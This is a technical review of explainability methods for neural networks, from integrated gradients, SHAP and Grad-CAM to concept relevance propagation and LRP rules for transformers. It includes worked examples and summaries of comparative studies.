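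A program approximates the integral by a sum over points on the line. The attributions must add up to the difference between the network's scores at the input and the baseline, so a user can check their total and add points if it is off. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total to within 5% of that difference, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. A user can also add up the attributions for a group of inputs to find its share of the score. For one molecule in a drug-screening network, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

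### Propagation methods

Guided backpropagation, published in 2014, changes the gradient computation at each ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes back through a neuron if the neuron is active. Guided backpropagation also requires the incoming gradient to be positive, and sets it to zero otherwise. This makes no difference in the example, because both hidden neurons raise the score. But if the output were h₁ − h₂, the gradient would be (−1, 1.5) and guided backpropagation would give (1, 1), because it discards everything that passes through h₂. The resulting maps are sharp, but they leave out much of the evidence against a class, and they hardly change when someone replaces the network's weights with random ones.

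DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input, the baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its weighted sum. If the reference is (0, 2), the weighted sum in h₂ rises from −1 to 1 but the neuron's output rises only from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. DeepLIFT needs only one forward pass for the input, one for the reference and one backward pass. In a network with a single hidden layer, the Rescale rule gives the same result as integrated gradients, because the ratio equals the fraction of the straight line from the reference to the input on which the neuron is active. In deeper networks the two methods can give different results.

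Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of continuing to the pixels. Such a layer consists of feature maps, grids of activations that each record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives feature map Aₖ a weight equal to the average gradient of the score over its Z positions, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

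L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ(p))

Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid, which may have only 7 by 7 positions, to the size of the photograph. Its maps look smooth largely because of this enlargement, so a bright patch can't show which detail inside it mattered. Grad-CAM takes about as much computation as a gradient, and the user's main choice is which layer to use.

Averaging the gradient also loses information. Suppose a layer has one feature map with an activation of 2 on both the left and the right, and the score is three times the left activation, minus the right activation. The gradients are 3 and −1 and their average is 1, so Grad-CAM highlights both sides equally, even though the right side lowers the score. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gets 6 and −2, which add up to the score of 4.

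### Perturbation methods

Occlusion covers part of the image, usually with a grey square, and records how far the score falls. Moving a 16-by-16-pixel square across a 224-by-224-pixel photograph without overlap takes 196 forward passes. The user must choose the size of the square and what to fill it with. The method needs no access to the network's weights. In the example, setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 4 to 2, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 3, so the attributions are 2 and 1.

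Occlusion can miss redundant evidence. If a photograph contains the same watermark twice and either copy is enough for the network, covering one copy doesn't change the score, so both get an attribution of zero. RISE hides many random parts of the image at once and gives each pixel the average score over the masks that leave it visible. This usually takes thousands of forward passes for a photograph. The example has only four possible masks, with scores of 0, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 3.5 when x₁ is visible and 3 when x₂ is visible. These values are useful only for comparing pixels, because a pixel with no influence would get the average over all masks, here 2.25, instead of zero.

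LIME also hides random parts of the input, but it then fits a linear model to the resulting scores and uses the coefficients as attributions. For photographs, it usually hides superpixels, which are regions of similar colour or texture. The user's main choice is how much weight to give masks that hide only a little, and this can change the attributions even if the network stays the same. If only the masks that hide the least count, LIME gives (2, 1) in the example, the same as occlusion. If all four masks count equally, it gives (2.5, 1.5). Any other weighting that favours masks that hide less gives a result between these two.

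SHAP takes its attributions from a problem in economics, how to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its members. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is the average amount by which it raises the score when the d features join one by one in random order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In the example, x₁ raises the score by 3 when added first and by 2 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The increases for x₂ are 2 and 1, so its Shapley value is 1.5.

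There are 2^d subsets of d features. A table with 7 columns needs 128 evaluations, but one with 20 needs about a million, so programs usually evaluate only a random sample of the subsets. KernelSHAP uses the same linear fit as LIME, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the fit includes every mask.

### Why one network gives so many answers

The table collects the results. The baseline is (0, 0) except in the last row.

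| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.5 | change in score per unit of change in the input |
| SmoothGrad | 2.67 | 0.58 | the same, averaged over noisy inputs |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 3 | 1 | share of the change in score on the way from the baseline |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | loss when one feature disappears |
| RISE | 3.5 | 3 | average score while the feature is visible |
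| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | average gain when the feature joins the others |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | share of the change in score from that baseline |

The attributions of 3 and 2 for x₁ differ because of the neuron h₂. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), x₁ and x₂ grow together and h₂ stays active. Setting only x₁ to zero lowers the sum inside h₂ to −1, but the ReLU outputs zero, so the score falls by 2 instead of the 3 that the gradient predicts. Shapley values average the attributions over both orders of adding the inputs. Adding x₁ first gives 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, while adding x₂ first gives 2 to each.

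None of these rows contains an error. The occlusion result shows how removing a watermark would change the score, and the gradient shows how making it slightly brighter would. A map of Shapley values may not show either effect.

### Choosing a baseline

With a baseline of (0, 2), x₂ gets zero because it is the same in the baseline and the input, so x₁ gets credit for the whole rise in the score from 2 to 4. These attributions explain why the score is higher than at (0, 2), whereas the earlier ones explain why it is higher than at (0, 0).

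For photographs, integrated gradients with a black baseline give black pixels zero even if they are evidence, as most LRP rules do. In the apple example from the first section, the map for a network that detects the dark shadow in the corner could be nearly blank there. A white baseline would make the shadow visible but hide evidence in white areas. The baseline can also be a blurred copy of the photograph or random noise, or the results can be averaged over many training photographs used as baselines, which takes correspondingly more computation. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier finding that a zero baseline and a mean baseline can give opposite signs to most features of the same input.

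*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content. A near-zero score isn't enough, because slightly altering a picture of a microscope can make a network's score for "elephant" zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration. The paper's preferred baseline for photographs is a black image. It adds that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, though this claim rests on plausibility.

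Shapley values require a similar choice, because v(S) needs some value for the absent features. The interventional option fills them in from a baseline or from other examples, regardless of the features that remain. The conditional option uses the values expected given the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over which is better. Interventional values can depend on inputs that never occur in the data, while conditional values can credit a feature the model doesn't use because it is correlated with one the model does use.

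The choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values matters when looking for shortcuts. Suppose every bruised apple was photographed with the shadow and every unbruised one without it, and the network uses only the bruise. Conditional values divide the credit equally between the bruise and the shadow, because the shadow predicts the bruise. This would wrongly suggest that the network takes a shortcut. Interventional values give the shadow no credit, because computing them includes testing the network on an apple with the shadow and no bruise. A careful tester would want to photograph the same combination.

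### Axioms

Researchers have tried to choose between methods by listing axioms that any good attribution should satisfy. Two of them came up in the discussion of LRP. Completeness fixes the total of the attributions, and implementation invariance requires equivalent networks to get the same attributions. A third axiom, sensitivity, requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and get different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.

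| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | no | no | yes |
| Gradient times input | in special cases | no | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows how DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance with two small networks:

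f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, while integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as implementation invariant in one table and as conditionally invariant in another, and this example supports the second entry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as satisfying implementation invariance. That is true of KernelSHAP, which uses only the network's outputs, but DeepSHAP, a faster version for deep networks, uses DeepLIFT's rules and can violate the axiom.

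The sources also disagree about LIME. Sarpong and Commey say it satisfies sensitivity, but Sundararajan and colleagues say the region it explores may lie entirely in a flat part of the function. Both can be right about different versions of LIME, because hiding a feature completely moves it all the way to the baseline, while adding a little noise keeps it near its original value.

Sensitivity is a weak requirement because it applies only when the input differs from the baseline in a single feature. Occlusion satisfies it and still gives zero to both copies of the duplicated watermark.

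Sundararajan and colleagues argue that integrated gradients are the natural choice. Integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete and implementation-invariant method, but they prove that only the straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. The proof covers only methods that use a single path, so it doesn't rule out Shapley values, which average over several. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assign the whole score of 1 to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values give ½ to each. They concede that preferring one of these results seems "somewhat subjective". The axioms can rule out some methods, but they don't determine which of these two to use or which baseline to choose.

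### How often the methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought that the numerical values from different methods could not be compared. The data scientists considered two methods to disagree when they chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

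The researchers then compared six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. On a neural network that predicts risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the features one method ranked high tended to rank low under the other. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank.

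For photographs, how well the methods agreed depended on the size of the features. Krishna and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The agreement on regions may be high partly because the regions came from hand-drawn outlines of objects, so a typical photograph would have only a few to rank.

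On the tables of defendants and loan applicants, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. We would expect this from the example network, because the first pair measures sensitivities and the second measures contributions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity because each method then fails in its own way. That may be part of the explanation, but the methods also disagreed on logistic regression, a nearly linear model whose weights can be read directly.

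In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for the defendant model. In 68% of cases, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed, even though, according to the paper's appendix, the experimenters had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings agreed best. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition.

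People who choose an attribution method by intuition favor explanations that seem plausible. One participant remarked that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the model did rely on these features, gradient times input, the least popular method, would have given the most useful warning.

Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or good documentation, and five had no way of resolving them. Only two mentioned measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore describes 12 of the 14 people.

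*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but the training changes the model instead of explaining the original one, and two methods that agree can both miss a shortcut the model relies on.

### One function, many approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a common description of eight methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP. Each one fits a linear model g to the network's function f by minimising the average error over some neighbourhood of the input:

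g* = argmin_g E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input x, and ℓ measures how far g is from f after the change. The methods differ only in ξ and ℓ. For SmoothGrad, ξ is random noise added to the input, and ℓ compares the gradients of f and g. Shrinking the noise to zero gives the ordinary gradient. For integrated gradients, ξ is a random number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole input, moving it along the line between a zero baseline and x. For LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, ξ is a mask that switches features off, and ℓ compares the scores of f and g.

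Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If f is not linear, any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error in some other neighbourhood at least as large as the distance between f and the closest linear model. In the example network, the gradient at (1, 2) gives the linear model 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is exact for every nearby input. At (0, 2), however, it predicts 1, while the network's score is 2. So there is no best explanation until someone specifies which changes to the input matter.

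They also propose choosing among methods by testing whether the explanation recovers the network when the network is linear. This test favours sensitivities, because the contributions in a linear model change with the input, as the table in the first section showed. Someone who wants to know what made up a particular score would not count that variation as a failure.

Han and colleagues list guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT among the methods that don't fit the framework. They show that gradient times input does fit, so LRP's basic rule also fits in a ReLU network without biases, where the two are the same. LRP with α = 1, β = 0 can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output, which an accurate linear fit to the function would not do. When its map disagrees with a gradient map, the reason may not be a different choice of neighbourhood.

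### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers rarely know what a correct attribution would look like. To have a known answer to compare against, Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, like weather. From the equations, they computed the true sensitivities and contributions of the three variables and compared them with the results of saliency, gradient times input, LRP, integrated gradients and SHAP. They conclude that the groups of methods measure different things and do not approximate a single true explanation. The groups differed most clearly in the sign of their attributions, so maps that show only absolute values hide much of the difference.

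The network's forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999, but its attributions could be furthest from the physical ones where it forecast best. The attribution methods are not necessarily the cause, since a network can learn to forecast well without learning the physics.

For image classifiers, much of the recent work concerns vision transformers, networks that divide a photograph into square patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-offs among current methods in *Learn to Rank*. They count gradients and Grad-CAM as propagation methods, which are fast but often tied to one type of network and biased towards edges. Perturbation methods measure effects directly, but need many forward passes and usually score whole patches, which gives blocky maps. Newer perturbation methods search for the order of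 patches that does best in deletion tests for each photograph.

Schinagl and colleagues instead train a second network to produce the heat maps, a method they call Amortized Hybrid Attribution. This network learns to rank pixels so that the classifier's probability falls quickly when the top pixels are removed and rises quickly when they are added to a blank image. Once trained, it produces a map in one forward pass. They report consistent improvements over existing methods and maps that follow the outlines of objects more closely. The improvements are less surprising if they were measured by the same criterion the network was trained on. Maps with sharp outlines look more plausible, but they don't necessarily show more faithfully how the classifier decides.

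## Can relevance show what the network saw as well as where?

A heat map that is bright on a dog's head doesn't show whether the network responded to the fur, the shape of the snout or the colour of the eyes. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in networks that identify birds. The heat maps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. For a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the map is brightest on the black eye and a red stripe, but the network could have responded to either their colour or their shape. The paper proposes concept relevance propagation (CRP), which computes separate heat maps for separate parts of the network and uses example images to show what each part responds to.

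### One map per channel

These parts are usually channels, another name for the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines. A single filter, a small set of weights, produces each channel, so all its neurons respond to the same pattern at different positions. LRP already computes the relevance of every hidden neuron on its way to the pixels, and adding it up over a channel gives the channel's share of the output score. To find the pixels that this share comes from, CRP sets the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero and continues the backward pass:

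Rᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here mⱼ is 1 if neuron j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In the small network from the earlier sections, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ can stand for two channels. At the input (1, 2), the basic rule gives these maps:

| Relevance that passes through | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| h₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| both (ordinary LRP) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

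The ordinary map gives x₂ a relevance of 1, which does not show that x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂. However, CRP maps also depend on the choice of LRP rules. With α = 1 and β = 0, the map for h₂ is (1, 0), which again leaves out the negative effect of x₂.

The totals can also show that the brightest part of a heatmap is not always the most important. In a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that a channel for fur contributed more relevance than one for eyes. The eye looked more important in the ordinary map because its relevance was concentrated in a few pixels, while the fur's was spread over many.

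A map can also start from a channel's activation instead of the output score. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses both kinds of map on a network that takes DNA sequences and has an output for each cell type. If the output of the small network were h₁ − h₂, a map of h₂ that starts from the output would be (−2, 1), because h₂ would lower the class score. A map that starts from h₂ itself would still be (2, −1), because it shows what activates h₂ regardless of how later layers use it.

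### Choosing examples by relevance

A channel's heat map still gives only a location. To find out what the channel responds to, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which it has the most relevance, and call this relevance maximization. The results can differ because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂) from the activations of two channels. In one photograph the activations are 10 and 12, so the neuron outputs 0 and passes back no relevance. In another they are 4 and 1, so the neuron outputs 3. If its relevance is also 3, the basic rule gives the first channel 4 and the second −1. Relevance maximization would therefore choose the second photograph for the first channel, even though the channel is more active in the first photograph.

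Achtibat and colleagues give an example from VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes activated one channel most strongly, but the channel was most relevant for alligators, crocodiles and limousines, which were mostly grey. It had 5.1% of the absolute relevance in its layer for the top alligator photograph, the second-largest share, but 0.8% for the ambulance photograph that activated it most, where it ranked 27th.

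These percentages also come from LRP, so they can't show that the relevance examples describe the channel better. Two filters in the first layer of a bird classifier give firmer evidence, because their weights are easy to read. Both activated most strongly on green images, but the relevance examples for one of them were yellow. That filter has negative weights for blue, while the other has negative weights for red. Since a yellow pixel combines red and green, only the filter that suppresses blue should respond to it. Achtibat and colleagues confirmed this with patches of uniform colour. Adding red to green barely changed the "yellow" filter's activation but strongly reduced the other's.

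Relevance examples show only how the network uses a channel in the available images. A developer who wants to know what else might activate the channel after deployment also needs the activation examples, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both.

### A watermark on a safe

Achtibat and colleagues used these techniques to audit a version of VGG-16. For a photograph of a safe, the ordinary heat map highlighted a band across the middle that contained a watermark. They identified the channels with the most relevance in the band. One of these, channel 361, activated strongly on thin white lines such as spider webs and whiskers, but its relevance examples mostly showed written characters.

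They then searched for other classes in which channel 361 was relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carried similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye. The channel also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers, so removing it could damage legitimate classifications.

To see how much the network depended on the watermark, they set the 20 most relevant channels in the band to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence. They concluded that the channels help the network recognise the safe but are not decisive. This intervention is better evidence than the maps alone, but it covers only one photograph, and switching off a channel also removes any other uses it has. They also say the intervention verifies that the network works correctly on safes without watermarks, but that would need a test on photographs without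 them. Pasting the watermark onto pictures of other objects would show more directly what it contributes.

### The study with black borders

To find out whether CRP helps people, Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants recruited online saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether it had affected the prediction. Each of five methods had its own group of 25 people. Guessing would give 50% in both columns:

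| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with relevance examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

LRP and SHAP came between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Participants rated the integrated gradients and LRP maps as the clearest and the CRP explanations as the least clear.

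The CRP group saw example images as well as heat maps, so the study doesn't show which helped. Participants also knew that the border was the feature to look for, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the group size so that the differences would be significant. Unless they fixed that size in advance, the small p-values they report overstate the evidence.

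### Comparing a decision with typical ones

A network has hundreds of channels in a single layer, and nobody can inspect them all for every image. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, propose prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which summarise how a network usually recognises a class. For each training image of the class, PCX records the relevance of every channel in a layer as a vector ν. It then fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these vectors:

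p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

Each Gaussian N stands for one strategy. Its centre μᵢ is the prototype, λᵢ is its share of the images, and Cᵢ describes how the channels' relevances vary together. For a new image, p(ν) measures how typical the decision is, and ν − μᵢ shows which channels have more or less relevance than usual. One flamingo image, for example, had more relevance on water and less on red than the prototype. SpRAy, an earlier method from LRP's developers, clusters whole heat maps instead, so it groups images by where the relevance lies.

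Dreyer and colleagues used PCX to find mislabelled images in ImageNet, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat", and several possible shortcuts. The most relevant channel in the prototype for "carton" responded to a grey Chinese watermark. Because the watermark was typical of the class, an audit of only unusual decisions would have missed it. In one group of unusual decisions, the images showed cats sitting in cartons, and features of the cats raised the score for "carton". Dreyer and colleagues based these findings on heat maps and example images, and didn't test them by removing the watermarks or the cats.

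In another test of the prototypes, a program had to assign images to the right one of eight related animal classes by finding the nearest prototype. It succeeded for 56% to 71% of images with LRP's epsilon rule, depending on the network, but never for more than 42% with activations. Some of this advantage may arise because the backward pass starts from the output for one class, so the relevance vector already contains information about that class. The difference was much smaller in a test that involved switching off the channels that mattered most in the prototype. On VGG-16, LRP scored 12.2 and the better activation method 11.9. Gradient times input also scored 12.2, as we would expect from its equivalence to the basic rule.

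PCX can also flag images that don't belong to any class the network was trained on. For networks trained on bird species, it ranked a bird above an unrelated image in 98% of pairs on average, against 92% for the network's own confidence. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another collection of photographs, an existing method did slightly better. PCX wrongly classified a blurred picture of an unrelated scene as a typical "Windsor tie", because many training images of ties were blurred and the network had a relevant channel for blur.

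### Searching a network with a second model

With CRP and PCX, a person still has to look at the examples and name what they have in common. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, give this task to a second model, usually a version of CLIP. CLIP converts images and text into vectors, with similar vectors for a picture and a phrase that describes it. For each channel, SemanticLens takes the images that activate it most, uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part, and averages their CLIP vectors. A user can then type "watermark" and get the channels whose vectors are most similar to that word's vector. SemanticLens chooses its examples by activation, although Achtibat and colleagues argued for relevance. It uses relevance to measure how much each channel matters for a class.

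A SemanticLens audit begins with two lists of phrases, one for features the network should use and one for features it should not. For the class "ox" in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the first list included curved horns and the second palm trees. SemanticLens matched relevant channels to palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen.

Dreyer and colleagues tested this result with generated images that contained these features but no ox. When an image contained only one of the features, a real photograph of an ox got a higher "ox" score in more than 98% of pairs. This fell to 91% when all three appeared together, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of those images. The features raise the score, but a palm tree alone rarely raises it as high as an ox does. In each of 26 further classes, SemanticLens found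 some relevant channels for background or unwanted features, such as snow for "shovel". The ox result suggests that such a match is weak evidence of how strongly the feature affects decisions.

Another test shows that the search can miss part of a shortcut. In a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, SemanticLens found neurons for rulers, plasters and red skin. Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, but tinting images of harmless lesions red still lowered accuracy on them by more than 20%. Other neurons must have carried information about redness.

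The labels can be doubtful. The paper describes neuron 179 in one layer of ResNet-50 as a detector of long-furred animals on grass, and later links the same neuron to Indian people. The neuron may respond to both, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. Human judges also struggle to label channels. Achtibat and colleagues admit that striking details in the example images distracted them from what a channel responded to, and they recommend hiding everything outside the channel's heat map. This narrows down the possible labels, but confirming one like "written characters" still requires an intervention, such as adding or removing writing.

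### Channels with several meanings

A channel that responds to unrelated things has no single right name. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) try to split such channels. They take the 100 images that activate a channel most and compute which channels in the layer below contributed to the activation in each image. If the channel responds to both lipsticks and boars, as one in ResNet-50 seems to, the contributions should form two clusters. PURE treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. When they used CLIP to compare the images, PURE's clusters were more uniform than those from an earlier method based on activations. However, the method must be given the number of clusters to look for, and Dreyer and colleagues list their reliance on models like CLIP to judge interpretability as a limitation.

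A more general approach is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature has a single meaning. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the activations of such features and the presence of labelled concepts in images. But a feature can be present without affecting the output, so an audit also needs attributions.

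Splitting activations into features can also break up visual concepts. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) finds that with standard sparse autoencoders, the feature for an object stays inactive on parts of it. A relevance map for that feature would leave those parts out even if the network used the whole object. The paper proposes an autoencoder suited to the spatial structure of images, which recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings but reproduced the activations somewhat less accurately.

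Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025), in *From What to How*, combine sparse autoencoders with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one replaced a feature's activation. In CLIP, they found hundreds of features with surprising meanings, linked to ambiguous words, compound nouns, writing in images and accidents of the training data. SemanticLens relies on CLIP for its labels, so CLIP's errors can end up in an audit of another network. For example, a search for "crane" might return channels for both the bird and the machine. A model trained for the subject, like the one used for skin images, may reduce such errors. SemanticLens also leaves a person to inspect the channels that match no phrase, but that inspection would miss a channel with a confident but wrong label.

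## Does relevance propagation work on transformers and language models?

LRP's standard rules suit networks that add up activations with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, compute some of their weights from the input, and the standard rules either lose relevance at those steps or count it twice. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several sets of repaired rules, which do better than gradients and attention maps in most deletion tests. However, these sets produce different maps, and which set scores best depends on the test.

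### What a transformer computes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and chooses the next token from those with high scores. A heat map colours each token of the text by its relevance to one of these scores.

Tokens exchange information through attention. To update one token, an attention head computes a query from that token, and a key and a value vᵢ from every token i. Multiplying the query by token i's key gives a matching score qᵢ. The softmax function, which also turns a classifier's output scores into probabilities, converts the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output y is the weighted sum of the values:

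pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σₖ exp(qₖ)

y = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

For example, suppose two tokens have matching scores of 1.1 and 0 and values of 4 and 8. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a token's list of numbers and divides the results by the list's standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it calculates the mean and standard deviation again for each input, so developers can't merge it into the layer before it.

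### Why the standard rules fail

Attention multiplies weights pᵢ by values vᵢ, and both depend on the input. Gradient times input, which equals LRP's basic rule in simple ReLU networks, counts such products twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, the derivative with respect to the first factor is 3, so the first factor gets 2 × 3 = 6. The second factor also gets 6, for a total of 12.

Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. Doubling its inputs leaves its output unchanged, whereas it would double the output of a ReLU network without biases. The relevances of the inputs therefore add up to zero. Developers usually add a small constant ε to the variance, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that a fraction ε/(variance + ε) of the relevance then remains. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 10⁻⁶, that is about one millionth. In one of their transformers, which classified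 handwritten digits, the sum of the attributions even tended to fall as the output score rose.

### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, so the basic rule applies. In the example, the first token gets a relevance of 3 and the second gets 2. In software, this only requires computing gradient times input with those quantities held fixed.

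The drawback is that queries and keys get no relevance. Suppose a user asks what colour a car is, and the word "colour" makes an attention head attend to the word "red". "Red" gets relevance through its value, but "colour" gets none through this head, even though it caused the head to attend to "red".

Ali and colleagues tested their rules by adding tokens to an empty text, most relevant first, and measuring how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, their method scored 0.908, against 0.847 for gradient times input. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, scored 0.713, and a random order scored 0.664. Their method came first on all nine datasets. Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule, which scored 0.907 on SST-2 by itself. The attention rule alone scored 0.855, and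 on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, it did slightly worse than gradient times input.

### Rules for softmax and products

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the normalisation rule but also send relevance through the attention weights. Their product rule divides relevance equally among the factors, so each factor of 2 × 3 = 6 gets 3. For a matrix product with entries Oⱼₚ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ, the rule first divides the relevance of Oⱼₚ in proportion to the terms of the sum and then halves each share:

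R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) · R(Oⱼₚ)

The formula for Vᵢₚ is the same except that the sum runs over j. For the softmax, they use a Taylor expansion at the actual input, which gives

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ))

In the example, the products 0.75 × 4 and 0.25 × 8 have relevances of 3 and 2. Each relevance is split equally between the weight and the value, so the weights get 1.5 and 1, and so do the values. The first matching score then gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the second gets zero. The negative sign is correct, because giving more weight to the first token, whose value is only 4, would lower the output of 5. Ali and colleagues' rules can't show this effect.

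However, the values and matching scores now hold only about 2.1 of the 5 units of relevance. The rest stays in what Achtibat and colleagues call a hidden bias of the softmax. They argue that the scores can't account for the whole output because the softmax produces equal weights even when all the scores are zero.

Their deletion tests on tokens and image patches measured the area between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves, where larger is better. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, and LLaMA 2-7B is a language model that classified film reviews from IMDB and predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles:

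| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

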